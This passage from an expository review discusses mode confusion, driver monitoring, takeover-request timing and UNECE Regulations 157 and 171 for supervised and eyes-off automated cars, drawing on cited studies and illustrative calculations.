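| Driver switched off supervised mode by accident | 6 | 3 |
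| Driver let go of the wheel in supervised mode, against instructions | 11 | 5 |
| Driver kept hands on the wheel in eyes-off mode, which was allowed | 12 | 3 |
| Driver was unsure of the mode after a takeover | 3 | 3 |

Some drivers also tried to start the eyes-off mode where it was not available, but the counts are unreliable. The article reports four such drivers in its text and 15 in its table. The thesis gives identical figures for this error and for incomplete takeovers, which suggests that someone copied a row by mistake. The figures fit incomplete takeovers better, because they are much higher for one of the displays, and Kim describes incomplete takeovers as much more frequent with that display.

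Mode confusion was clearest in three drivers who did not know which mode they were in after their first takeover. Two of them were surprised that the car had not gone back to supervised mode. The panel showed manual driving, so the car had passed the first stage of the test and the confusion arose later. With three cases among 16 drivers, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 46 per cent, so the study shows that this confusion happens but not how common it is.

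Almost every driver made at least one incomplete takeover. Some put their hands on the wheel without pressing the buttons, probably because they assumed this was enough, and others pressed the buttons too briefly. In both cases the car stayed in eyes-off mode, while the driver might have believed they were driving. The button rule was partly a safety measure, since participants were told not to brake or steer in eyes-off mode. This error may therefore be less common in a car that lets drivers take over by turning the wheel.

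In the accidental changes from supervised to manual driving, the second and third stages failed together. Drivers had switched the system off by touching the brake or by pressing the accelerator for too long. They noticed only after some time that it was off, and then could not work out why. When the brake was the cause, the panel changed without a sound. Some of these drivers later repeated the mistake.

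Kim and colleagues use "mode confusion" broadly, to include drivers who know the mode but are unsure of their role or do not behave as the mode requires, so their table is not a count of false beliefs. The drivers also spent less than an hour with the car, with researchers beside and behind them. Most importantly, no comparison group drove a simpler car, so the study cannot show that having two automated modes caused the errors.

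In 2018, Feldhütter and colleagues compared alternating between supervised and eyes-off driving with having only supervised driving available. According to Kim and colleagues' account of the study, drivers lost track of the mode more and made more mode errors when they alternated.

Drivers also get confused in cars whose only automated mode is supervised. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier studies of such cars. In Banks and colleagues (2018), drivers failed to engage the automation properly and misjudged whether it was on, although the display showed its status. In an on-road study by Wilson and colleagues (2020), some drivers believed the car was in automated mode when they were responsible for driving. They often discovered a mode change from the car's speed rather than the display, much as Woods and Sarter's crews had discovered theirs from the aircraft's behaviour. Both studies predate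 the supervised systems that now drive through cities, so they are better evidence of how the confusion arises than of how often it happens today.

### What the car can observe about the driver

Observability also covers what the car can detect about the driver. Cameras and other sensors can register where the driver is looking, whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and how the driver is sitting. Carsten and Martens explain that this matters at level 2 because, if the car fails to steer into a bend, the driver can correct it in time only with eyes on the road, a foot ready to brake and at least one hand on the wheel.

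Hands were the main signal in the supervised cars of about 2017 that Carsten and Martens reviewed. Some of those cars accepted any hand on the wheel. Others required the driver to turn it slightly, whether or not the turn was appropriate. The time that drivers could keep their hands off before a warning varied enormously:

| Car | First visual warning | First sound |
|---|---|---|
| BMW 7 Series | 4 seconds | 25 to 40 seconds |
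| Volvo V90 | 12 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Mercedes E-Class | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| Tesla Model S | 3 minutes | 3 minutes 15 seconds |

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers five kilometres in three minutes. The manufacturer decides when a warning starts, so a long delay does not show that the sensor was slow.

Carsten and Martens want level 2 drivers to keep their hands on the wheel almost continuously, because people who no longer have to steer tend to conclude that they can stop watching the road. They cite a simulator experiment in which participants were free to do other things during automated driving. Those who had previously used hands-off lane keeping together with adaptive cruise control watched a video for 43 per cent of their time on the motorway.

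Manufacturers have since introduced hands-free supervised systems, which remove a useful sign of mode confusion. In the Gothenburg car, drivers could let go of the wheel only in the eyes-off mode, so letting go in supervised mode was a visible mistake. In a car with a hands-free supervised mode, drivers may let go in both modes, so the car has to rely much more on their gaze to detect confusion.

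Neither hands nor gaze shows what the driver believes. Kim and colleagues filmed the drivers and the wheel, recorded what the drivers said as they drove and interviewed them for about half an hour afterwards. They still could not determine why five drivers had let go of the wheel in supervised mode. The drivers might not have understood the instructions, might have been testing the system, might have thought they were in eyes-off mode, or might have known the mode had changed but kept a habit from eyes-off driving. In two of the 11 cases, the drivers' hands hovered near the wheel, which suggests they were testing the system. A camera can distinguish hovering hands from hands in the lap, while a sensor in the wheel might register both as hands off.

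A car has much less evidence about the driver than those researchers had, and a more accurate eye tracker would still record only where the driver was looking. Intentions are as hard to detect as beliefs, because a driver may glance at a mirror before changing lanes or as a routine check.

Drivers' use of the controls can reveal more. Someone who repeatedly holds down the eyes-off buttons on a road where that mode is unavailable almost certainly misunderstands when it works. Hands on the wheel after a takeover request, while the eyes-off mode is still active, suggest that the driver thinks the takeover is complete. Kim and colleagues propose that when a driver repeats an error, the car could display the reason for it. To do this, the car would have to compare the driver's actions with the active mode, which isn't necessary for checking attention alone. Carmakers also use monitoring to trigger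 warnings and lockouts, which are ways of directing the driver.

### Does showing more help?

If drivers misread the mode, an obvious remedy is to show them more. The evidence that this works is mixed at best.

More signals do not guarantee that the driver notices any of them. In Wilson and colleagues' study, drivers failed to notice that they had accidentally switched off the automation, even though a sound accompanied the change on the display. Kim and colleagues used no sound when drivers braked, and they infer from Wilson's result that adding one might not have made much difference.

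More information can also improve drivers' understanding of a system without eliminating mode confusion. Kim describes an experiment by Monsaingeon and colleagues (2021) that tested two displays for an automated car that the driver must supervise. One showed the road scene as if from outside the car, and the other showed the state of the automation. The road scene helped drivers understand what the system could do, but mode confusion occurred with both displays.

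Carsten and Martens suspect that a rich display can mislead drivers. The Tesla Model S of about 2017 showed the surrounding vehicles, the type of lane markings and even the vehicle in front of the car ahead. They argue that this is better at building trust than at preparing a driver to intervene. The driver must compare the display with the road to discover what the car has missed, which takes attention away from the road. They report no experiment that tested this. Drivers may still want such a display. Four of the Gothenburg participants said that it was valuable to see what the car had detected, and one wanted it "just for my security".

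Of the two displays in Gothenburg, display A was minimal, with colours and icons, while display B showed a picture of the car and more text. The designers of B meant it to show what the car was doing and what the driver had to do. Eleven of the 16 participants preferred B, four preferred A and one said it depended on the mode.

Drivers failed to complete a takeover 16 times with A and three times with B. If every driver received all the planned requests, there were 64 with each display, so the failure rate was about one in four with A and one in 21 with B. The likely reason is that both displays asked the driver to take over, but only B said to press and hold the buttons. However, all three cases of confusion about the mode after a takeover occurred with B. Kim does not think B caused them, and three cases are too few to tell. Some participants also complained that B had too much text to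 read during a takeover.

Telling drivers what to do at the moment they had to do it seems to have helped, rather than showing them more in general. Woods and Sarter had given a similar answer for cockpits. Adding an indicator or an alarm for each new problem produces more data and makes it harder for crews to pick out what matters. Woods and Sarter wanted displays that draw attention to changes, show what should happen next and let pilots spot anything abnormal at a glance. Their model was the moving map, which shows in one picture where the aircraft is and where it is going.

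Carsten and Martens apply much the same thinking to cars. They recommend a sound as well as a visual signal whenever steering or speed control switches off. They also suggest changing the whole look of the display depending on whether the driver shares control, only monitors, or is currently responsible for neither. At the roadworks, the entire panel might change colour and a sound might play as the eyes-off mode ended, while a message showed that lane keeping would stop in 200 metres. A driver could hardly miss these signals, and the display would pass both the second and third stages of the test.

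Designers still have to decide how often to use such signals. Woods and Sarter warn against alerts that sound whenever the automation does something, because these distract people from more serious tasks. An alarm set at a fixed threshold often comes too early or too late. Woods and Sarter prefer feedback that builds up gradually as the automation approaches its limits.

Another way to reduce mode confusion is to change the modes instead of the display. Sarter and Woods recommended fewer and simpler modes, and Feldhütter and colleagues' comparison suggests that this would help in cars. BMW and Mercedes have in effect simplified their cars by dropping the eyes-off mode, though neither gave mode confusion as the reason. Carsten and Martens would let drivers switch a system on only where it works well, which would spare them from learning most of its limits.

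Kim also concludes that the display could not have prevented all the errors in Gothenburg, because the car's rules for changing modes caused some of them. She found in an online survey that drivers had no dominant idea of what those rules should be, so whatever a manufacturer chooses will surprise some people at first. Kim and colleagues recommend using the same rule every time so that drivers can learn it. The ban in Regulation 157 has the advantage of being such a rule.

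A driver who knows which mode is on may still not know how long the car can sustain it. Carsten and Martens are sceptical of a proposed "health bar" that would show how reliably a self-driving car was working. The cars they reviewed often indicated that they had detected the lane markings but then drove out of the lane.

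## Predictability, tested on takeover requests

A driver who starts reading in eyes-off mode has to anticipate whether and when a takeover request will come, and what the car will do until the driver has control. A driver can predict one of these correctly without being able to predict the others. One driver may be sure that a request will come before the motorway exit but not know whether there is time to finish the chapter. Another may be surprised by every request, yet know that the car will keep steering for the next few seconds.

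The car must also be able to predict the driver's behavior, because it can't determine how early to issue a takeover request without estimating how soon the driver will respond. Response times vary greatly between drivers.

### Planned, sudden and missing requests

How much a driver can anticipate depends on the kind of event:

| | Will a request come? | When? | What will the car do meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
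| Planned request, eyes-off mode | Yes, and the route shows why | Predictable, if the car displays a countdown | Keep driving, then stop before the event if nobody responds |
| Sudden request, eyes-off mode | Probably at some point, but the driver cannot foresee this one | When the car detects the problem | Keep driving if it can, then begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre |
| Failure without a request, supervised mode | No | The driver must judge from the road | It may stop steering, or steer the wrong way |

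The roadworks example could belong in any of these rows, depending on which mode is active and whether the roadworks are on the car's map.

Most research on how much time to give drivers concerns the first row. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) covers only planned requests, such as those before the end of a motorway section, a construction area or severe weather. Liang argues that the automated car needs an automated fallback when the car ahead brakes suddenly, because there is too little notice to choose a time budget.

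In the third row, the driver has to predict the failure. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with supervised automation. They reviewed the recordings and kept 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, with no turn, lane change or red light to explain the takeover. Where the driver braked or steered, the driver began doing so before the system switched off in 65.6 per cent of cases.

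Wang and Zhou also looked for what prompted the takeovers. They used a standard model of how people follow the car ahead, in which braking depends largely on "looming", the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. A car closing at 5 m/s on another 25 metres ahead has a looming value of 0.2 per second. They fitted the model to drivers' behaviour after takeovers, then used it to simulate one second of human driving during the assisted approach. Drivers were more likely to take over when the actual looming exceeded what the model predicted.

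This suggests that drivers intervene when the car closes in more than they would have if they were driving, although the recordings don't show what the drivers were thinking. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners install themselves, so the drivers may have been unusually interested in how their cars behave.

### How long drivers take

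Takeover time usually means the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers often define as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

The most widely used takeover times come from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 129 studies. According to Liang, the times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reused the data and counted 519 values, explains that each value is the mean for one condition of a study. Liang instead describes the data as 520 takeovers. A condition with a mean of three seconds could easily include a driver who took eight, so the meta-analysis cannot show what share of drivers would miss a given deadline.

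It is more informative about what makes drivers faster or slower to take over. Yan, Pichen and colleagues (2024) summarize its main results in *Compilation of suitable safety indicators for the evaluation of Human-Machine Interaction*, a report for the German Federal Highway Research Institute. Drivers took over sooner when the time budget was short, when they were not holding a device or looking at something else, when they had practised a takeover before, and when the request included sound or vibration.

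Drivers can take far longer to resume control when they are not under time pressure. According to Wang and Zhou, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reported times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for non-urgent takeovers. At 100 km/h, the slowest driver would have travelled 714 metres before taking control. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should publish the whole distribution of times because an average doesn't show how slow some drivers are.

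Tests on real roads give shorter takeover times than simulators do. Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers in automated cars that four manufacturers were testing in California. Mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across the manufacturers. Professional test drivers probably expect to intervene, so these times may not reflect how quickly someone absorbed in a film would respond. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite on-road experiments with a hidden human driver in which participants also responded faster than in simulators, and became faster over several rides.

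A driver's takeover time also depends on how much time the car offers. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, listed by Liang, the mean was 2.10 seconds with a five-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a seven-second budget. Wu and colleagues (2024) tried budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and found means of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Drivers evidently use some of the extra time when they have it, although the mean fell between the 11-second and 15-second budgets.

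### Why a fast response may not be a good takeover

Yan and colleagues reviewed 38 papers to compare takeovers prompted by a stationary hazard, such as a broken-down car, with those prompted by a moving one, such as a braking car ahead.

| Average | Stationary hazard | Moving hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.49 s | 2.32 s |
| Time until a hand is on the wheel | 1.80 s | 2.31 s |
| Hardest braking | 4.4 m/s² | 6.1 m/s² |
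| Time to collision | 3.29 s | 2.39 s |

Time to collision is how long it would take the car to hit the hazard if neither changed speed. Drivers took over slightly faster when the hazard was moving, but they braked much harder and came closer to a crash.

The comparison shows that takeover time can improve while the margin for error shrinks, but it does not show that speed caused the rougher driving. A braking car is more dangerous than a parked one, so hard braking may have been the correct response, and Yan and colleagues point out that the time budgets need to be considered too. They required only four studies for each measure, and as few as one for each type of hazard, so some averages may come from only a few experiments.

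The danger can also keep growing after the driver has taken over. In 2,031 of the takeovers Wang and Zhou studied, the car was closing on the one ahead. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Some of this is unavoidable, since a car already closing on another needs time to slow down. But a safety assessment that stops once the driver has control will often miss the most dangerous moment.

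Attention may take longer still to recover. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds after a request, or more than 400 metres at motorway speed, before they looked at the road as much as in ordinary driving.

Response speed and quality also seem to depend on different things. In a simulator study, Liang found that drivers with better situation awareness responded sooner, especially with reflexive actions. The overall quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the mental effort a driver has left for new demands.

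A slow response still leaves the driver less time to manoeuvre. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, call the time left after the driver's first deliberate input the "takeover buffer". In the same simulator, 57 people did a memory task while travelling at 100 km/h. When they were seven seconds from a crash site, they received a takeover request and had to change lanes to get past it. Each person did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and different memory tasks. Nobody crashed, and drivers with a buffer of five or six seconds were the most satisfied, felt the least at risk and braked most gently.

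However, the budget was always seven seconds, so a driver with a six-second buffer was one who had responded within about a second. The experiment shows that quick responders did well on this task, but not that slow responders would do as well with more time, because no driver was given more. Denser traffic made the same seven seconds harder to use, and drivers braked and steered more sharply and came closer to a collision.

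### Seven seconds, ten seconds and the slowest drivers

To set a time budget, a designer would want to know how individual takeover times are distributed. An invented distribution shows how the calculation works. Suppose that takeover times are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let the median be 2.7 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms 0.6. The share of drivers whose takeover time T is longer than a budget of b seconds is then

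P(T > b) = 1 − Φ(ln(b/2.7) / 0.6)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a seven-second budget, ln(7/2.7) is 0.953. Dividing by 0.6 gives 1.59, and 5.6 per cent of the curve lies above that.

| Time budget | Distance at 100 km/h | Drivers who have not responded in time | Drivers with a buffer under 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 194 m | 5.6% | 69% |
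| 10 seconds | 278 m | 1.5% | 15% |

The last column counts drivers who take more than two seconds to respond with a seven-second budget, or more than five seconds with a ten-second one. Three extra seconds therefore help ordinary drivers at least as much as the very slow ones. If five seconds is a comfortable buffer, most drivers would be short of time with a seven-second budget, even though nearly 95 per cent of them respond before it runs out.

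These percentages depend heavily on how much drivers differ. With the same median, 0.9 per cent would miss the seven-second deadline if the log standard deviation were 0.4, and 11.7 per cent would miss it if it were 0.8. Studies that publish only a mean omit the spread, which is the most important figure here. The illustrative distribution also has far too short a tail for unhurried takeovers, since it implies that fewer than one driver in 10,000 would take as long as Eriksson and Stanton's slowest participant.

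On these figures, 1.5 per cent of drivers would not have responded after ten seconds, the earliest that Regulation 157 normally lets the car begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre. About 0.1 per cent would still not have responded when the car stopped about seven seconds later. For a planned event such as roadworks, the car must allow time for both the wait and the stop, so it stops before the roadworks if the driver is very slow to respond.

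The ten seconds give much less protection when an event is sudden. With the 7.2-second budget from the roadworks example, about 5 per cent of drivers would reach the end of the markings without responding. Their safety would depend on what the car did in the meantime, so drivers need to be able to predict the car's behaviour as well as the request.

### Fixed thresholds and adaptive time budgets

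A car that always issues its request seven seconds before it reaches its limit is using a fixed alarm threshold. Klein and others, in their 2004 list of challenges, shared Woods and Sarter's objection to such thresholds and contrasted them with human teamwork. Unlike a fixed threshold, people who work well together judge what a colleague needs to notice at that moment and can see that someone is struggling before they fail.

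A seven-second takeover budget may be too short for a driver with a laptop open in heavy traffic and unnecessarily long for one already watching the road. The suitable budget also depends on speed. Liang cites a study by Tanshi and Söffker that found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

A very early takeover request gives drivers more time, but they may mistake it for a false alarm, especially if they cannot see the problem yet, and go back to what they were doing. One compromise is to issue two signals, first a notice to prepare and then a request to act. Zhang and colleagues tested such a system in a 2025 experiment. Drivers were most satisfied with seven seconds between the signals, and they paid more attention to their other task when the gap was nine seconds.

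Researchers have also proposed adaptive time budgets, which the car sets separately for each takeover. The basic formula is

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

Liang and colleagues based the buffer on how much more or less time their participants said they would have liked. Their rule adds 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.7 seconds would get 9.05 seconds, or 251 metres at 100 km/h. A driver with a predicted time of six seconds would get 11.3 seconds, or 314 metres. The car could not give either driver that much time if its cameras first detected the roadworks at 200 metres.

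The rule has an odd drop just above three seconds. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. Liang and colleagues suggest that people who responded very quickly wanted a longer buffer because they had rushed. That may be true, but a practical system would need a smoother rule, so that a tiny change in the prediction near the boundary couldn't change a driver's budget by almost a second.

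On average, the rule came 13 per cent closer to the drivers' preferred budgets than a fixed budget of seven seconds did. This is a weak test because most participants wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of nine seconds might have done about as well. Liang and colleagues did not report that comparison, and no one drove with the adaptive version.

Takeover time also depends partly on the time budget, which complicates prediction. If the car predicts a slow response and allows more time, the driver may use it and respond even more slowly. The prediction would then seem correct partly because the car acted on it.

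### Predicting whether the driver is ready

Adaptive budgets require the car to predict takeover time before it issues the request. Driver monitoring supplies some of the data, but a model has to turn it into a forecast.

Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues developed DeepTake, which they describe in an automotive entry also titled *Considering human/machine interactions*. It uses a neural network to predict whether the driver will respond to a takeover request, how long this will take, and how good the takeover will be. The inputs are physiological measurements, a questionnaire from before the drive, the driver's current activity and data from the car. The network sorts takeover time and quality into three classes each.

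The quality classes are based on how well drivers swerved around an obstacle without going too far sideways. A sideways movement of 3.5 to 7 metres counted as high quality, 7 to 10 metres as medium, and less than 3.5 metres as low, because the car had stayed in its lane. By this measure, a driver who braked safely to a halt behind the obstacle would have been rated low. A model trained on these labels learns to predict performance in one manoeuvre rather than whether the driver can cope.

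Earlier models that predicted only takeover time or only takeover quality were between 61 and 79 per cent accurate, which Pakdamanian and colleagues consider too low for practical use. Liang stresses that underestimating takeover time has different consequences from overestimating it. An underestimate may leave the driver too little time to respond, while an overestimate mostly reduces comfort. A cautious design would therefore lean towards overestimating takeover time, but not so far that it causes too many false alarms.

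Liang's model predicts takeover time itself, whereas DeepTake predicts a class. Once the model included how much spare capacity drivers felt they had, thirteen further characteristics, such as driving experience and takeover style, did not significantly improve it. Leaving them out would simplify the model, but the drivers reported their spare capacity in a questionnaire, and a car on the motorway would have to infer it from something else.

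Pakdamanian and colleagues suggest that if the predicted takeover time is longer than the notice the car can give, the car could warn the driver to become less absorbed in the other activity. The car can make this comparison for planned events, but for sudden ones the available notice is unknown. If the system always assumes the shortest possible notice, it will keep interrupting a driver who chose the eyes-off mode in order to read.

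### Eight driving assessors in traffic jams

Bazilinskyy and colleagues found in November 2024 that experienced drivers also try to predict takeover requests. Their eight participants were professional assessors who train driving examiners for the CBR, the Dutch driving-test authority. Each sat in the back of a Renault Espace at a dummy steering wheel, facing a screen with a live view of the road, while a hidden professional driver controlled the car. In traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h, the participants could switch on what they believed was an eyes-off system. They described their thoughts aloud during the drive.

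An orange screen with a sound meant a non-urgent takeover request, and a red one meant an urgent request. Participants took over by pressing two buttons on the wheel. In total, they received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, and they took over another 43 times without a request.

When a request appeared, the drivers almost always pressed the buttons at once, whatever the request's colour, and worked out the situation during or after the takeover. One agreed that this had been a startle reaction. They also wanted to know the cause of the request. "You immediately start looking for a reason," said another, who did not find one. They were more confident with requests they had expected, such as those before a tunnel.

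Some requests had no reason behind them because the experimenters could issue them at random, so the confusion was partly a product of the experiment. Real cars could cause the same confusion, though, when a sensor fails or the software detects something that the driver cannot see. The dummy wheel did not steer the car, so the study also cannot show whether those instant responses would have led to good driving.

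Many of the unrequested takeovers happened because the assessors could predict the car well and did not like what they expected to happen. If the car drove slowly and left a large gap, they expected other drivers to cut in, so they took over to keep up with the traffic. How often this happened depended on the experimenter, since some let such situations develop further than others.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that the assessors treated a level 3 system as level 2, which casts doubt on whether drivers can disengage. The instructions weaken this conclusion, because the assessors were told that they could look away but also that their primary task was to monitor the system and take over whenever necessary. They were also experts at watching traffic, and thinking aloud probably made them watch it more closely. Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary drivers may be much less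 vigilant. They propose that learners should have to show that they can actively supervise a car before they qualify to use one that lets them look away, much as pilots must master manual flight before training on advanced autopilots.

The researchers used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify themes in the transcripts and choose quotations. Two other models gave broadly similar results, though one divided the material into eight themes instead of four. With eight participants, the study is most useful for showing what drivers may be thinking when a request arrives, which cannot be learned from response times alone.

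### Software updates and systems that learn

Drivers learn to predict a car by using it, and a software update can make some of what they have learned wrong. After a Mercedes update extended Drive Pilot to certain construction zones, for example, a driver who had learned that roadworks always led to a takeover request would have been wrong about some of them. The car could do more, but the driver no longer had a simple rule for when to expect a request. An update that removed an ability would be more dangerous, particularly in supervised mode, where the car might fail without a request in a place it used to handle.

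Klein and others warned that making automation more adaptable could make it less predictable, and that people might become reluctant to adjust their behaviour to a system that kept adjusting to theirs. In Liang's adaptive framework, the car measures how each takeover went and revises its strategy for the next. A driver who responded quickly several times might therefore receive less notice the next time, after learning to expect enough time to finish what they were doing.

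The size of these effects is unknown, because none of the experiments above compared the same drivers before and after an update or had them use an adaptive system over a long period. Learning could also help, since a car that has recorded fifty takeovers by a driver should be better at predicting the next one. But the same learning may make the car harder for the driver to predict.

Designers can limit the harm by changing only the timing of requests. If the signal always looks and sounds the same, and the car always responds the same way afterward, a driver surprised by a request can still predict the next few seconds. Regulation 157 already standardizes much of that sequence. A countdown could show how much time the driver has, at least for planned events. Changes to where the system works are harder to convey. The manufacturer can describe them in a message after the update, but the pilots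 Sarter and Woods studied could explain a rule when asked and still forget it when they needed it.

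## Directability, or who can change what the other does

A driver who fails to predict what the car will do may still avoid harm by changing it in time. If the car drifts towards the cones at the roadworks, whether the driver expected it matters less than whether steering brings the car back. The car must also be able to change what the driver does, for example by getting a driver who is reading to look up.

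### Influence, override and switching off

Johnson and colleagues count orders, suggestions and warnings as direction. In a car, direction ranges from these to stronger measures. A driver who asks for a longer gap to the car ahead influences the automation, which still controls the speed but does so differently. A driver who presses the accelerator overrides it, and for the moment only the driver's input counts. Switching the system off ends the car's part in the driving.

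UNECE's Regulation 171 on supervised systems makes much the same distinction between overriding the system and switching it off. It defines an override as a temporary intervention through the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering. The system may stay active during an override, as long as the driver's input has priority. "Off" is a separate mode that the driver must be able to choose at any time.

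| Driver's action | What the car must do | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates harder than the car | Give way on speed | The car resumes speed control by itself |
| Brakes harder than the car | Give way on speed | The car waits for a separate action by the driver |
| Turns the wheel | Give way on steering, against no more than 50 newtons of effort | The car may tolerate small corrections, such as steering round a pothole |
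| Switches the system off | Stop assisting | No other continuous steering or speed control may start by itself |

The first two rows could easily confuse a driver. Someone who has often felt the car take over again after they pressed the accelerator may expect the same after touching the brake. Several drivers in Gothenburg ended supervised mode with the brake and did not notice for some time.

Eyes-off systems, too, must let the driver override them at any time, according to the introduction to Regulation 157 in the copy that MarkLines hosts.

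In an emergency, the car can act when the driver fails to, for example by braking automatically, but it cannot stop the driver from driving. A lockout does not do this either, because it denies the driver the use of the automation and leaves them to drive.

### Speed, distance and delay

Most of the direction that drivers give is mild. Under Regulation 171, either the driver or the car can lower the speed of a supervised car, but going above the limit takes a deliberate act by the driver. The driver can set a maximum speed, while the car has to determine and display the speed limit. If the driver has set 100 km/h and the limit drops to 80 at roadworks, the car must lower its maximum to 80, although the manufacturer may let the driver confirm or reject the change first. If the driver had set 70, the car would stay at 70. The driver can still exceed the limit with the accelerator, and the car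 then has to display a signal, but it must not offer a standing offset such as "always 10 km/h over".

Drivers have more freedom over following distance, and may keep a gap of less than two seconds (56 metres at 100 km/h). A car meets the rule if it permanently displays the chosen gap to the vehicle ahead, or if it informs the driver, the first time the system comes on in a drive, that the gap is set below two seconds.

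A driver might also want to delay a takeover, perhaps to finish an email. In eyes-off mode, the driver can normally delay it by about ten seconds just by not responding. Explicitly asking for more time would be better, since it would show that the driver had noticed the takeover request.

How long the car could postpone a takeover request depends on the road. At 100 km/h, it needs about 375 metres to wait ten seconds for a response and then stop. If it announces a motorway exit one minute ahead, it has 1,667 metres, so it could postpone the request by up to 46 seconds and still stop before the exit if the driver never responded. If it first detects roadworks at 200 metres, it could not postpone the request at all.

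### Who starts a lane change

Regulation 171 classifies lane changes and other manoeuvres by who starts them. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver gives the command without a prompt from the car. In a driver-confirmed one, the car proposes the manoeuvre with a visual signal and waits for the driver to confirm. In a system-initiated one, the car notifies the driver and then proceeds unless the driver intervenes.

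Even after the driver confirms a lane change, the car must not begin it if the way is blocked or the reason for it no longer applies. The car must also leave enough room that a vehicle approaching from behind need not brake harder than 3 m/s². If it suppresses a lane change, it must alert the driver with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Either the driver or the car can therefore prevent a manoeuvre that requires the driver's confirmation.

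Before a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car only gives notice, so a driver who does nothing has consented, perhaps without knowing it, whereas doing nothing when the car proposes a manoeuvre means refusing it. Under the 2024 text, the car should give at least three seconds' notice where possible, which is 83 metres at 100 km/h. But it need not tell drivers to look at the road until they have looked away for five seconds, so someone who turns to a passenger for three seconds could miss the whole notice without being warned.

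Drivers have some protection, because the car must not begin a manoeuvre while it detects that the driver is disengaged. But a look at the road can count as re-engagement after as little as 200 milliseconds, which is hardly long enough to find out what the car is about to do, let alone object.

Whether the driver's hands are on the wheel matters here too. In the studies that Yan and colleagues reviewed, drivers took about two seconds on average to get a hand back on the wheel after a takeover request. A supervising driver should be quicker, having watched the road, but one who took two seconds would have about a second left to stop the lane change by steering.

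The original regulation left the detailed rules for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists as adopted a first series of amendments that provides for these manoeuvres and for skipping requests to hold the wheel. The entry also reports that UNECE's World Forum, which votes on these rules, agreed by 41 votes to none to delete references to system-initiated manoeuvres to prevent misreading of the regulation. The deletion presumably applies to the original version, since the first amendments are partly meant to permit these manoeuvres.

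A second series, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would extend system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than motorways and to periods when the car isn't prompting the driver to hold the wheel, with closer monitoring of the driver in return. A UNECE working party adopted the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for a vote in June. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but thought the extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to repair safety defects, which does not really answer the question.

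GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) also lists a supplement that would let cars withhold hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. The working party sent it to a vote in November 2026.

*Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a report from the Hungarian motoring site Vezess, notes that the driver remains responsible for these manoeuvres, including any traffic rule they break. Holding the driver responsible for a lane change is fair if they had a real chance to veto it, but three seconds' notice on a display may not give them that chance.

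### Two forces on one wheel

In the arrangements described so far, either the driver or the car is in control. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the steering wheel at once, and the driver can feel which way the car is steering. The driver can follow that force, resist it or override it without first switching anything off.

A simple model shows what happens when the forces oppose each other. Suppose that driver and car each pull the wheel towards the angle they want, and pull harder the further away it is, like two springs. Let θ be the angle of the wheel, D and C the angles that the driver and the car want, and d and c the stiffness with which each pulls. If we ignore the tyres' own tendency to straighten the wheel, it comes to rest when the two pulls are equal:

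d(D − θ) = c(θ − C), so θ = (dD + cC) / (d + c)

The wheel settles at an average of the driver's and the car's target angles, weighted by how strongly each steers towards its target. Suppose the driver is trying to turn the wheel 6 degrees to the left to give a cone more room, while the car's target is 3 degrees to the right, to get back to the middle of the lane. If the driver applies 1 newton-metre for each degree the wheel is off target and the car applies half that, the wheel ends up 3 degrees to the left, with each applying 3 newton-metres against the other.

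On a wheel 38 centimetres across, that is a force of about 16 newtons at the rim, which a driver would notice but could sustain. Regulation 171 limits the force needed to override a supervised car's steering to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, which is a torque of 9.5 newton-metres on the same wheel.

Averaging the driver's and the car's steering is harmless when both are aiming for nearly the same path, but it can cause a collision when they are aiming for different paths that would each have worked. If a fallen cone lies in the middle of the lane, the driver may try to steer left around it while the car tries to steer right. If both act on the wheel with equal stiffness and aim for equal angles in opposite directions, the wheel stays straight and the car hits the cone.

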